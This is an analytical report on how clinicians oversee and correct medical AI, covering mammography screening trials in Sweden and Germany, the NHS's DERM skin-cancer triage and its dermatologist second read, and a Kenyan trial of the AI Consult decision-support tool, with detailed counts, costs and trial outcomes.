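Radiologists in the AI arm could correct the software by finding cancers it had scored low or by clearing women it had flagged. Lång and colleagues published the counts for the first 39,996 women in that arm. In the table, "extra high" means roughly the top 1% and is listed separately from the other scores of 10.

| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Not recalled |
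|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 30,205 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 6,170 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,385 | 227 | 72 | 2,158 |
| 10, extra high | 2 | 490 | 189 | 136 | 301 |

The software also failed to score 306 mammograms, which went through ordinary double reading. Radiologists recalled five of those women and found no cancers.

#### Cancers with low scores

Radiologists found 36 cancers among women with scores of 1 to 9, or 15% of all cancers found. Thirty of the 36 had a score of 8 or 9, where the software could also mark suspicious spots, so the software may have helped radiologists find some of them. At scores of 1 to 7 there were no marks, and radiologists found only six cancers in more than 30,000 mammograms, or about one in every 5,000.

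Radiologists recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, of whom 36 had cancer and 404 did not. Some of the 36 cancers may have been found because of symptoms rather than the images, since 114 of the 440 women had reported a symptom such as a lump. The software analyses only the mammogram, so for those women the radiologists had information that it did not.

A catch rate would also require the number of low-scored cancers that radiologists missed. Lång and colleagues could not report this in 2023 because the interval cancers had not yet appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the same version of the software gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers in Norway, which allows a rough estimate. If the share was similar in MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers had scored 1 to 9. If 15% of the 338 cancers found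 at screening had also scored 1 to 9, radiologists caught about 50 low-scored cancers. They would then have caught roughly half of all the cancers that the software scored below its top level.

That figure probably understates their skill, since many of the 45 would have been invisible at the time. A score of 9 is also only loosely an AI error, because it only reduced the number of readers from two to one and was never used to declare a woman healthy.

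#### Flags that radiologists dismissed

Radiologists did not recall most of the women the software scored as high risk. Of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, they recalled 416 and found cancer in half of those recalled. They dismissed 301 of the 490 extra-high-risk flags, despite the instruction to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the whole trial, the software flagged 655 women as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 38.9% of them and dismissed the other 400 or so.

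Hernström and colleagues take this as proof of the importance of the radiologist's final say. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 2,875 recalls instead of 861. But neither they nor Lång and colleagues report how many of the women with a score of 10 whom radiologists did not recall had cancer. Based on the Norwegian figures, about 37 of the women with interval cancers would have had a score of 10, and one or more radiologists had cleared each of them. The real number may be lower, because MASAI's radiologists knew the scores and could act on them. Some of the 37 would have had no cancer visible at screening. For others, the score may have been a correct warning that a radiologist overruled.

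Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms did not rise, but false alarms are only half of the problem. A radiologist who relies on the software can also miss a cancer because the score is 3, which lowers the number of recalls. Measuring such misses directly would require an experiment that deliberately adds wrong suggestions to mammograms.

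Radiologists may have changed as they got used to the software. Those in the AI arm found 20% more cancers than those in the control arm among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Subtracting the early counts from the final ones gives about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 among the later women in the AI arm and 4.6 in the control arm. Hernström and colleagues suggest practice and growing trust as reasons, though chance could account for some of the change. The share of extra-high flags that led to a recall barely moved, from 38.6% to 38.9%, so if trust did grow, it did not make radiologists much more likely to recall women with the strongest warnings.

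#### The missing arm

The trial compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists without it. It had no arm in which the software decided alone, so its results can't separate the radiologist's contribution from the software's. The 2,875 recalls can't substitute for that arm, because a company selling the software for use without a radiologist would pick a stricter threshold than the one MASAI used to divide the work.

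Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer by having the AI and two radiologists assess the same mammograms. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone led to 0.98 times as many detected cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), while AI plus one radiologist led to 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore seems to have increased the number of cancers detected by around 6%. However, the AI worked alone only in the first reading. Hernström and colleagues explain that mammograms above the AI's threshold went to a meeting of two radiologists, who could still decide against a recall.

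To address part of the question, Lång's team is running the same software on the control arm's mammograms, she told Allegretto for *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The team can then compare how radiologists handled low-scored mammograms with and without knowing the score. If radiologists found clearly more of the cancers in these mammograms when they didn't know the score, knowing it probably made them less careful. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

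### PRAIM: a warning after the radiologist's decision

The German study PRAIM recorded more about how radiologists and the software interacted. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, as German rules require, and if either found it suspicious, the case went to a conference. For each mammogram, radiologists could choose whether to use an AI viewer made by Vara, a company that employs some of the study's authors.

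The AI tagged the mammograms it classified as clearly unsuspicious, about 57% of them, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". The radiologist first read these with no sign that the AI had selected them. A warning marking the suspicious area appeared only if the radiologist called the mammogram normal, and the radiologist then had to accept or reject it. The remaining mammograms got neither a tag nor a warning.

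At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. In that group, the safety net selected 3,959 mammograms and showed a warning on 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings (48%) and rejected 1,156. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in the group.

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have spotted some of them. Still, the software clearly corrected radiologists much more often than radiologists corrected the software. Among the mammograms the software tagged "normal", radiologists sent 8,032 to a conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers.

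| | Recalls | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted the AI's warning | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |
| Radiologist doubted the AI's "normal" tag | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |

Neither row includes the cases that everyone missed. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow up the women whose warnings radiologists rejected, because they could not yet tell which rejections were correct and which had missed a cancer. About 19% of accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. If the share among the 1,156 rejected warnings was only a tenth of that, radiologists rejected about 22 correct warnings, slightly more than the number of cancers they found in exams the AI had labelled "normal".

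Like Paige Prostate's prompt, the warning appears only after the radiologist has formed a view, but the "normal" tag is visible beforehand. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Tagged mammograms are probably easier to read, so the difference doesn't prove carelessness, but a shorter reading leaves less time to notice a cancer the software missed.

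The AI group had a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with a similar recall rate. This comparison is less secure than MASAI's because the women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. The corrected estimate held up in several checks, but it depends on a statistical correction that a randomised comparison wouldn't need.

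Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged "normal". The detection rate would have been 16.7% above the control group's instead of 17.6% above, and the recall rate 15% below instead of 2.5% below. Radiologists would have had less than half as much reading to do. Based on the AI group's actual counts, about 1,885 women without cancer would have avoided a recall, and 20 women with cancer would have gone undiagnosed at that screening.

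## Skin cancer referrals in the NHS: DERM and the dermatologist's second read

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, is software that sorts photographs of moles and other suspicious marks on the skin. In its early years in England's National Health Service (NHS), a consultant dermatologist (a senior skin specialist) re-read the cases that DERM would have discharged. The NHS now allows hospitals to drop this second read for most patients. The German researchers could only calculate the effect of a similar change, in which radiologists would stop reading mammograms that software had cleared.

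The NHS wants the software because dermatologists can't keep up with referrals. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, over 650,000 people joined the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than the standard 28 days for a diagnosis or an all-clear. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. According to its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer.

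### From photograph to discharge

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) describes how the system worked at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. A family doctor referred the patient to an imaging clinic, where a photographer or healthcare assistant recorded the medical history and photographed up to three lesions using a smartphone with a magnifying lens. DERM analysed the magnified images. It is not suitable for lesions that are wider than 15 mm, under hair, tattoos or nails, or on the palms, soles or genitals, so those went straight to a hospital dermatologist.

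DERM gives each lesion one of seven labels. Three are cancers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, and basal cell carcinoma, which is the most common and rarely spreads. Three are precancerous or atypical lesions, and the last is "benign". DERM picks the most serious label whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless explanation is more likely. The company set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas and two of the precancerous types.

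A patient could leave the urgent pathway only if DERM labelled every lesion benign. A hospital dermatologist reviewed everyone else's photographs remotely and decided what to do next.

For the second read, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked each proposed discharge within 48 hours. The consultant had the patient's history and the smartphone photographs, and could approve the discharge or overturn it and send the case to a hospital dermatologist. Second readers did not see the cases that DERM had flagged, so they could correct only one kind of error, a dangerous lesion that DERM had labelled benign. Hospital dermatologists had to catch the false alarms, and for some patients they also had sharper camera images.

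### Seven cancers in about 2,100 second reads

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an evaluation of DERM from Unity Insights and the University of Surrey. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary from a publicly funded research partnership, gives results for 9,649 patients at four sites. Three were hospital services: Chelsea and Westminster (4,010 patients), Bristol and Weston (2,868), and Ashford and St Peter's (2,234). The fourth was a community hub in Birmingham (537).

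DERM's sensitivity was 97.4% in the hospital services, and above 90% for melanoma at every site. These figures include only the cancers that somebody eventually found. If DERM and the second reader both mistook a cancer for a harmless mole, the error would not lower the sensitivity unless the patient came back.

Second readers overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges, or 36%. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of the 754. Seven of the 754 were cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. The 36% figure implies about 2,094 proposed discharges, so second readers found roughly one cancer for every 300 cases they read, or one for every 108 they overturned.

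The other 440 overturned cases were neither confirmed as cancer nor discharged by the hospital dermatologist. Some of these patients probably needed care. In Birmingham, Thomas and colleagues found that 97 of 1,430 lesions that the newer version of DERM labelled "benign" were precancerous or atypical, so an overturn that finds no cancer is not always a mistake. The 307 discharges are the clearest false overturns, and they alone make up about 15% of all the cases second readers saw.

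Thomas and colleagues also counted second reads for two versions of the software. The table combines their two hospitals.

| | Second reads | Overturned | Then discharged by hospital | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 206 | 12 |
| Version B, April to October 2022 | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 270 | 0 |
| Government-commissioned evaluation | about 2,094 | 754 (36%) | 307 | 7 |

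Thomas and colleagues concluded that the results justified removing the second read. Skin Analytics funded their study and took part in its design, its analysis and the decision to publish, and all the authors worked for the company or advised it. In their discussion section, they also understate the share of version A's overturned cases that were cancer. They give 1.2%, which is the figure for West Suffolk alone. The figure across both hospitals was 2.1%.

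Version B's clean record did not last. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, an independent assessment from the University of York, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) analysed company data from Birmingham and London up to September 2023. They assumed the data came from version B and found a sensitivity of 96.1% for any cancer. They estimated that without second reads, just under 1% of all lesions would be cancers that DERM wrongly discharged. Most would be basal cell carcinomas, but 0.2% to 0.3% of all lesions would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas.

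That works out at about one cancer in every 65 lesions that DERM would discharge, a much higher rate than the one per 300 second reads in the government-commissioned evaluation. Part of the gap may come from counting lesions instead of patients. A patient with one flagged lesion stays on the urgent pathway even if DERM wrongly labels another benign.

#### How many missed cancers did second readers catch?

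The overturn rate of 36% to 41% shows that second readers did not simply approve DERM's recommendations. If anything, they leaned towards overturning them, and the evaluators called their decisions "risk averse". It is much harder to establish how often they caught DERM's errors.

NICE cites an estimate that professional review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Out of 100 cancers, DERM would miss five and the second reader would find about three of them, or 60%. But the estimate comes from a service in Leicestershire where nobody independently checked the patients whom dermatologists discharged. Walton and colleagues concluded that they could not assess the combined accuracy of DERM and a dermatologist.

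### What a second read costs

NICE's 2025 guidance lists a price of £17 for each case that the company's dermatologist reviews. At that price, 2,094 second reads would cost about £35,600, or roughly £5,000 per cancer found. The amount actually paid may have been different, because the cases predate the guidance.

The estimate also rests on only seven cancers, so the long-run cost could plausibly be anywhere from about £2,500 to £12,700 per cancer found. On the same basis, second reads of version A cost about £2,200 per cancer found, while those of version B cost about £30,000 in total and found no cancers.

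The calculation treats each case as one patient. NIHR ARC KSS do not define a "case", and they seem to mix units elsewhere, reporting 5,678 lesions "out of 4,159 referred". A case is more likely to be a patient than a lesion, because a discharge covers all of a patient's lesions and Thomas and colleagues count second reads by patient. If the 2,094 cases were lesions, fewer patients would have needed a second read, and the cost per cancer would be lower.

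Other costs raise this figure. Skin Analytics charges another £8.20 when NHS staff review a case remotely, which would bring the total to about £6,000 per cancer if it applied to every overturned case. Dermatologists' time and any biopsies cost extra. Most of the seven cancers were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, so at most three were more serious, and each of those cost at least £12,000 to find.

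The second read corrected seven missed cancers and added at least 307 needless reviews. If all errors count equally, it does more harm than good, but a needless review means only that a dermatologist looks at some photographs and the patient worries for a few more days.

### Why six months of follow-up is too short

The evaluators found no evidence that second readers had wrongly discharged anyone, because no patient had returned with a cancer within six months. This is reassuring about fast-growing tumours that patients notice, but it is weak evidence about tumours that grow slowly or go unnoticed.

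A basal cell carcinoma can grow for a long time before it causes trouble, and a patient with a recent all-clear has less reason to worry about a slow change. Patients who do worry may go to a different hospital or join a routine waiting list. Skin Analytics told NICE that patients on a routine list can wait up to 12 months to see a dermatologist, so a patient could return to the family doctor within weeks and still have no diagnosis when the six months ended.

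Thomas and colleagues used the same six-month limit. Before July 2021, four lesions in their data went through the Birmingham pathway twice and proved to be cancer the second time. Only one came back within six months, so a six-month check would have missed the other three. DERM had not discharged any of the four as benign, so they do not count against the software, and some may have become cancerous between the two visits.

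Second readers approved about 1,340 discharges in the government-commissioned evaluation. Even if complete follow-up had found no cancer in any of these patients, the true rate of missed cancers could plausibly be as high as one in 450. At that rate, about three cancers would be missed in a group of this size, compared with seven caught.

England's national cancer registration service is a better source of evidence, and NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests using it. Linking discharged patients to that register would reveal cancers that other hospitals diagnosed and those found after a year or two.

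### From approval to use without a second read

DERM began as a class I device, the lowest-risk class. In June 2022 SGS, a certification company approved by Britain's device regulator, certified it as class IIa under the British UKCA scheme. The hospitals and the company used a second read as a precaution, though neither the certificate nor the law required one.

In February 2024 NHS England set a minimum certification for AI that makes diagnostic decisions on its own, either a UKCA certificate in class IIa or a European CE mark in class III, the highest-risk class. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a report for NHS England by the consultancy Edge Health, found that only DERM qualified. DermaSensor, which the FDA had authorised to inform family doctors' referrals, had neither.

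Edge Health also compared DERM with dermatologists on negative predictive value, the share of lesions cleared of melanoma that are free of it. DERM scored 99.8%, against 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. This measure is always high when melanoma is rare. The analysis covered 33,693 lesions, including 835 melanomas, according to Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*. A program that cleared every lesion would have scored 97.5%.

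NICE was more cautious at first. Its 2024 draft guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research and said that the NHS should meanwhile use DERM only with research or other special funding. The committee pointed out that at 95% sensitivity for melanoma, DERM working alone could send home one in 20 patients who had it.

An NHS service nonetheless began using DERM autonomously in December 2024, under the class IIa certificate (Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas, *Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World's First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*). DERM also had the class III CE mark by the time NICE issued its final guidance in May 2025. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the class III mark as authorisation to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight.

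#### NICE's conditions

NICE's final guidance, first numbered HTE24 and now listed as HTG746, reversed the draft. The change followed a panel's decision on formal objections, not a new trial. The panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. The test in that framework is whether the NHS can manage a technology's risks while researchers collect more data, and the panel thought it could.

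Hospitals may now use DERM for three years with ordinary NHS funding, provided that the company gathers the evidence NICE has asked for. NICE sets out three ways to reduce the risk of missed or delayed diagnoses:

- a healthcare professional reviews the case if the patient has black or brown skin;
- hospitals regularly monitor DERM's performance;
- hospitals use additional protocols "when necessary", such as a national governance framework or a professional review.

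For most patients, then, the second read is optional. Skin Analytics says that all these measures are guidance for hospitals to consider locally.

#### "Local confidence"

According to Skin Analytics, NHS England clarified its position in December 2025. Sites new to DERM should consider starting with a second read, and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence" in how they run the system. NHS England recommends a second read throughout the three years for patients with black or brown skin. It also tells sites to get each patient's informed consent before DERM analyses the images.

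NHS England does not define local confidence by a number of cases or a catch rate. NICE suggests that specialists agree on how many second reads to do at a new site, but does not specify a number. By contrast, Utah's plan for AI prescription renewals reduces doctors' review in set stages.

A hospital can't learn much about missed cancers from a short trial period. If one in 300 proposed discharges is a cancer, a hospital that does 300 second reads has a 37% chance of finding none, even if its dermatologists catch every one. It would need about 900 second reads to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A trial period is better suited to checking that staff take good photographs and exclude the right lesions, which is the purpose Skin Analytics gives for it.

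### The case for keeping the second read

The main reason to keep the dermatologist's second read is that DERM misses some cancers, including dangerous ones. The lay members of NICE's committee worried about this, and doubted that patients would trust an all-clear from a computer alone.

Staff and patients also find the second read reassuring. In the government-commissioned evaluation, 85% of patients who answered a survey rated the service as good or very good, and only 13% said they were uncomfortable with AI helping to determine their diagnosis, but the service they rated included a dermatologist's check. Some staff opposed removing the check at this stage, though NICE reports that the professionals the evaluators interviewed would accept its eventual removal if the data supported it.

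Walton and colleagues describe the resistance to using AI without a dermatologist as "substantial", especially among clinicians. They report that only 17% of consultants in Leicestershire were confident that AI could reliably tell benign from malignant lesions. NICE's draft mentions a staff survey on the same question with six respondents, and if it is the same survey, the 17% represents one person.

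There is very little evidence on how well DERM works on darker skin. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from patients with skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale. One was a basal cell carcinoma and two were precancerous. DERM correctly referred all three, but three cases are too few to estimate sensitivity. DERM also can't assess palms, soles and nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma.

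Skin Analytics says its platform can now automatically send patients with skin types V and VI to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, and that this affects 2% to 4% of patients. This second read works only if staff record skin type correctly. In Birmingham, they had not recorded it for 63% of lesions in the version A data and 35% in the version B data.

### The case for dropping it

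Second reads take up dermatologists' time, which is already in short supply in the NHS. A national review in 2021 found 159 vacancies for consultant dermatologists in England, about a quarter of all posts. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, which would be about 195,000 of the 650,000 referrals in 2023/24. At the rates in the government-commissioned evaluation, second reads for all the discharged cases would cost about £3.3 million a year, send about 70,000 patients on to hospital dermatologists and find around 650 cancers, mostly low-risk.

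The economic results weakly favour removing the second read. The evaluators estimated that DERM in hospital services returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, and that this could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In the community hub, removing it would reduce the return from £1.10 to £1.00. A separate model found slightly better health and lower costs without the second read at all four sites. It is hard to see why removing a check that finds cancers would improve health, and the evaluators called that part of the work broadly inconclusive because the data were inconsistent.

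Skin Analytics estimates that a hospital trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about £60,000 and the equivalent of 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. The £60,000 is consistent with the list price, at which it would pay for about 3,500 second reads. At the evaluation's rate, those reads would have found about 12 cancers. The trust would gain about 75 appointments for each cancer that a second read would have found.

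Whether that is a good exchange depends on how dermatologists use the time. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, Skin Analytics argued that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent pathways, where 441,000 patients were waiting. If more than one in 75 of the extra appointments led to an earlier diagnosis of an equally serious cancer, dropping the second read could help more cancer patients than it harmed. But NICE's clinical experts doubted that DERM would free much time overall, because many patients who leave the urgent pathway still need a routine appointment for another skin condition.

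NICE will review the evidence when the three years end in 2028. In March 2026 it changed its requirements so that comparing DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists who assess photographs is useful but no longer essential. It also asked for data on DERM with and without professional review, which should show how much dermatologist time the second read takes. The data will not show how many cancers the second read catches unless someone also follows up the patients whom DERM and the dermatologist agreed to discharge.

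## Primary care in Kenya: the completed trial of AI Consult

At Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, a program called AI Consult checks clinicians' decisions, whereas DERM's second readers checked a program's decisions. The clinician then chooses whether to make changes. In a completed randomised trial of AI Consult, patients fared about the same with and without it. As part of the trial, six doctors reviewed 1,000 of the program's most serious warnings and what the clinician did about each. They counted how often clinicians followed advice that the reviewers considered unsafe, a figure missing from the Swedish and British studies.

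### Who uses AI Consult, and how

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, not a doctor. Clinical officers study for three years and spend a fourth as supervised interns, then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

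*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the test orders, diagnosis or drugs, the system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o, without the patient's name. Penda's instructions to the model summarise the relevant treatment guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

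A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the officer can open or ignore the alert. Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer may then change the plan or leave it as it was. Patients do not see the screen. As with Paige Prostate's prompt, the warning comes after the clinician has formed a view.

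OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinical officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

### The 2025 study of 40,000 visits

On 30 January 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its officers at 15 clinics. It then compared the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits up to 18 April. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

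OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to count errors. They read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool, and scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a month's introduction, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in history-taking and 10% fewer in testing than officers without it.

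These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so by these doctors' standards roughly half of the patients still received flawed treatment.

The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them scored the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups and rarely creates one, so it doesn't explain the result. A more serious concern is that the doctors judged the care from notes alone. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult typically wrote about 600 characters per visit and those without it about 490, and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

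Penda also tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The software ran silently for officers without the tool, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. At first both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, which suggests that officers with the tool were often not seeing the alerts or were clicking past them. Penda then fixed technical faults, appointed champions at each clinic, coached officers and told them how their rates ranked against their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

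The coaching probably made the tool more useful, since the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month. But the left-in-red rate essentially measures how often officers agreed with the tool. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of officers left no visits in red, and some of them may have changed a sound plan just to clear a mistaken warning.

Patients reported no clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. Staff filed 12 safety reports, including one death in each group. In the AI group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Alerts did not always appear on the screen in those early weeks, and it is unclear whether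 the officer saw them. The software had also flagged the patient who died in the other group, a young adult with chest pain, but it ran silently in that group.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

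The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Officers could ignore the tool and had no added incentives to use it. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which officers had the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure, included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each possible failure, also without knowing the patient's group.

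| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult helps patients.

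#### Why the adjusted figure points the other way

Officers without the tool did slightly better in the raw counts, with an odds ratio of 1.08. The difference probably arises because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, they saw 90 and 585 respectively. If Zimmerman's patients are sicker than Pipeline's, the AI group will have more failures even if the tool works.

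An invented example with two clinics illustrates the effect.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 44 of 1,500 (2.9%) | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, yet the combined figures make it look harmful, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Adjustment removes most of the distortion by comparing officers within the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues do not report the number of failures at each clinic, so nobody outside the team can confirm that this happened.

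The adjusted odds ratio is the better guide to the tool's effect. NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the 23% is a reduction in the adjusted odds of failure. The actual number of failures was eight higher with the tool. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

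#### Better notes, similar outcomes

The six doctors also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the officers with AI Consult did clearly better on these ratings. Their odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times those of officers without it for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note.

Better plans may have had little effect on the main outcome because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, gives this explanation in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), saying that many common conditions clear up with little treatment. The two Penda studies fit this explanation. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits in the first study, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure.

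If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, failures would drop from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop from 20 to 10. Bilal Mateen, another author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of some good decisions. An officer who notices high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but the patient will probably feel no different two weeks after the visit.

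Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care, since officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record. Where the researchers counted specific actions, they found no clear gain. Officers with AI Consult prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever of at least 38°C, compared with 79% for officers without it. Officers with the software started treatment for 17% of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, compared with 24% for those without it. Chance could explain both differences.

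Return visits are an imperfect measure of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. If an officer rightly refuses a patient an antibiotic, the patient may come back and be counted as a failure.

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe. Independent reviewers attributed none of the study's 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths to it. But unlike MASAI, this was not a non-inferiority trial, and the researchers caution that it was too small to rule out rare harms. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial was not a step towards authorisation.

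### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

For the review of red alerts, the six doctors rated the advice in each alert and judged whether the officer had followed it and whether that choice was justified. The table gives the counts from Agweyu and colleagues' flow chart.

| Doctors' rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
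| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |
| Officer's choice justified | 284 | 180 | 86 | 18 |

#### Catching unsafe advice

The doctors considered 42 of the alerts unsafe to some degree. Officers rejected 17 of these outright, followed 16 partly and followed 9 fully. The catch rate was 40% if only outright rejections count, or 79% if officers who partly followed an unsafe alert always left out the dangerous part. Because the sample is small, the true value of the lower figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 56%.

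The 40% figure may overstate how often the officers recognised unsafe advice, because they could ignore an alert without noticing that it was wrong. They also ignored 22% of the safe alerts. If they had dismissed alerts at that rate without reading them, they would have ignored about 9 of the 42 unsafe alerts. They ignored 17, so at least some of them could tell bad advice from good. They rejected 6 of the 11 alerts in the worst category. Yet they fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice, 21% of the time compared with 20%.

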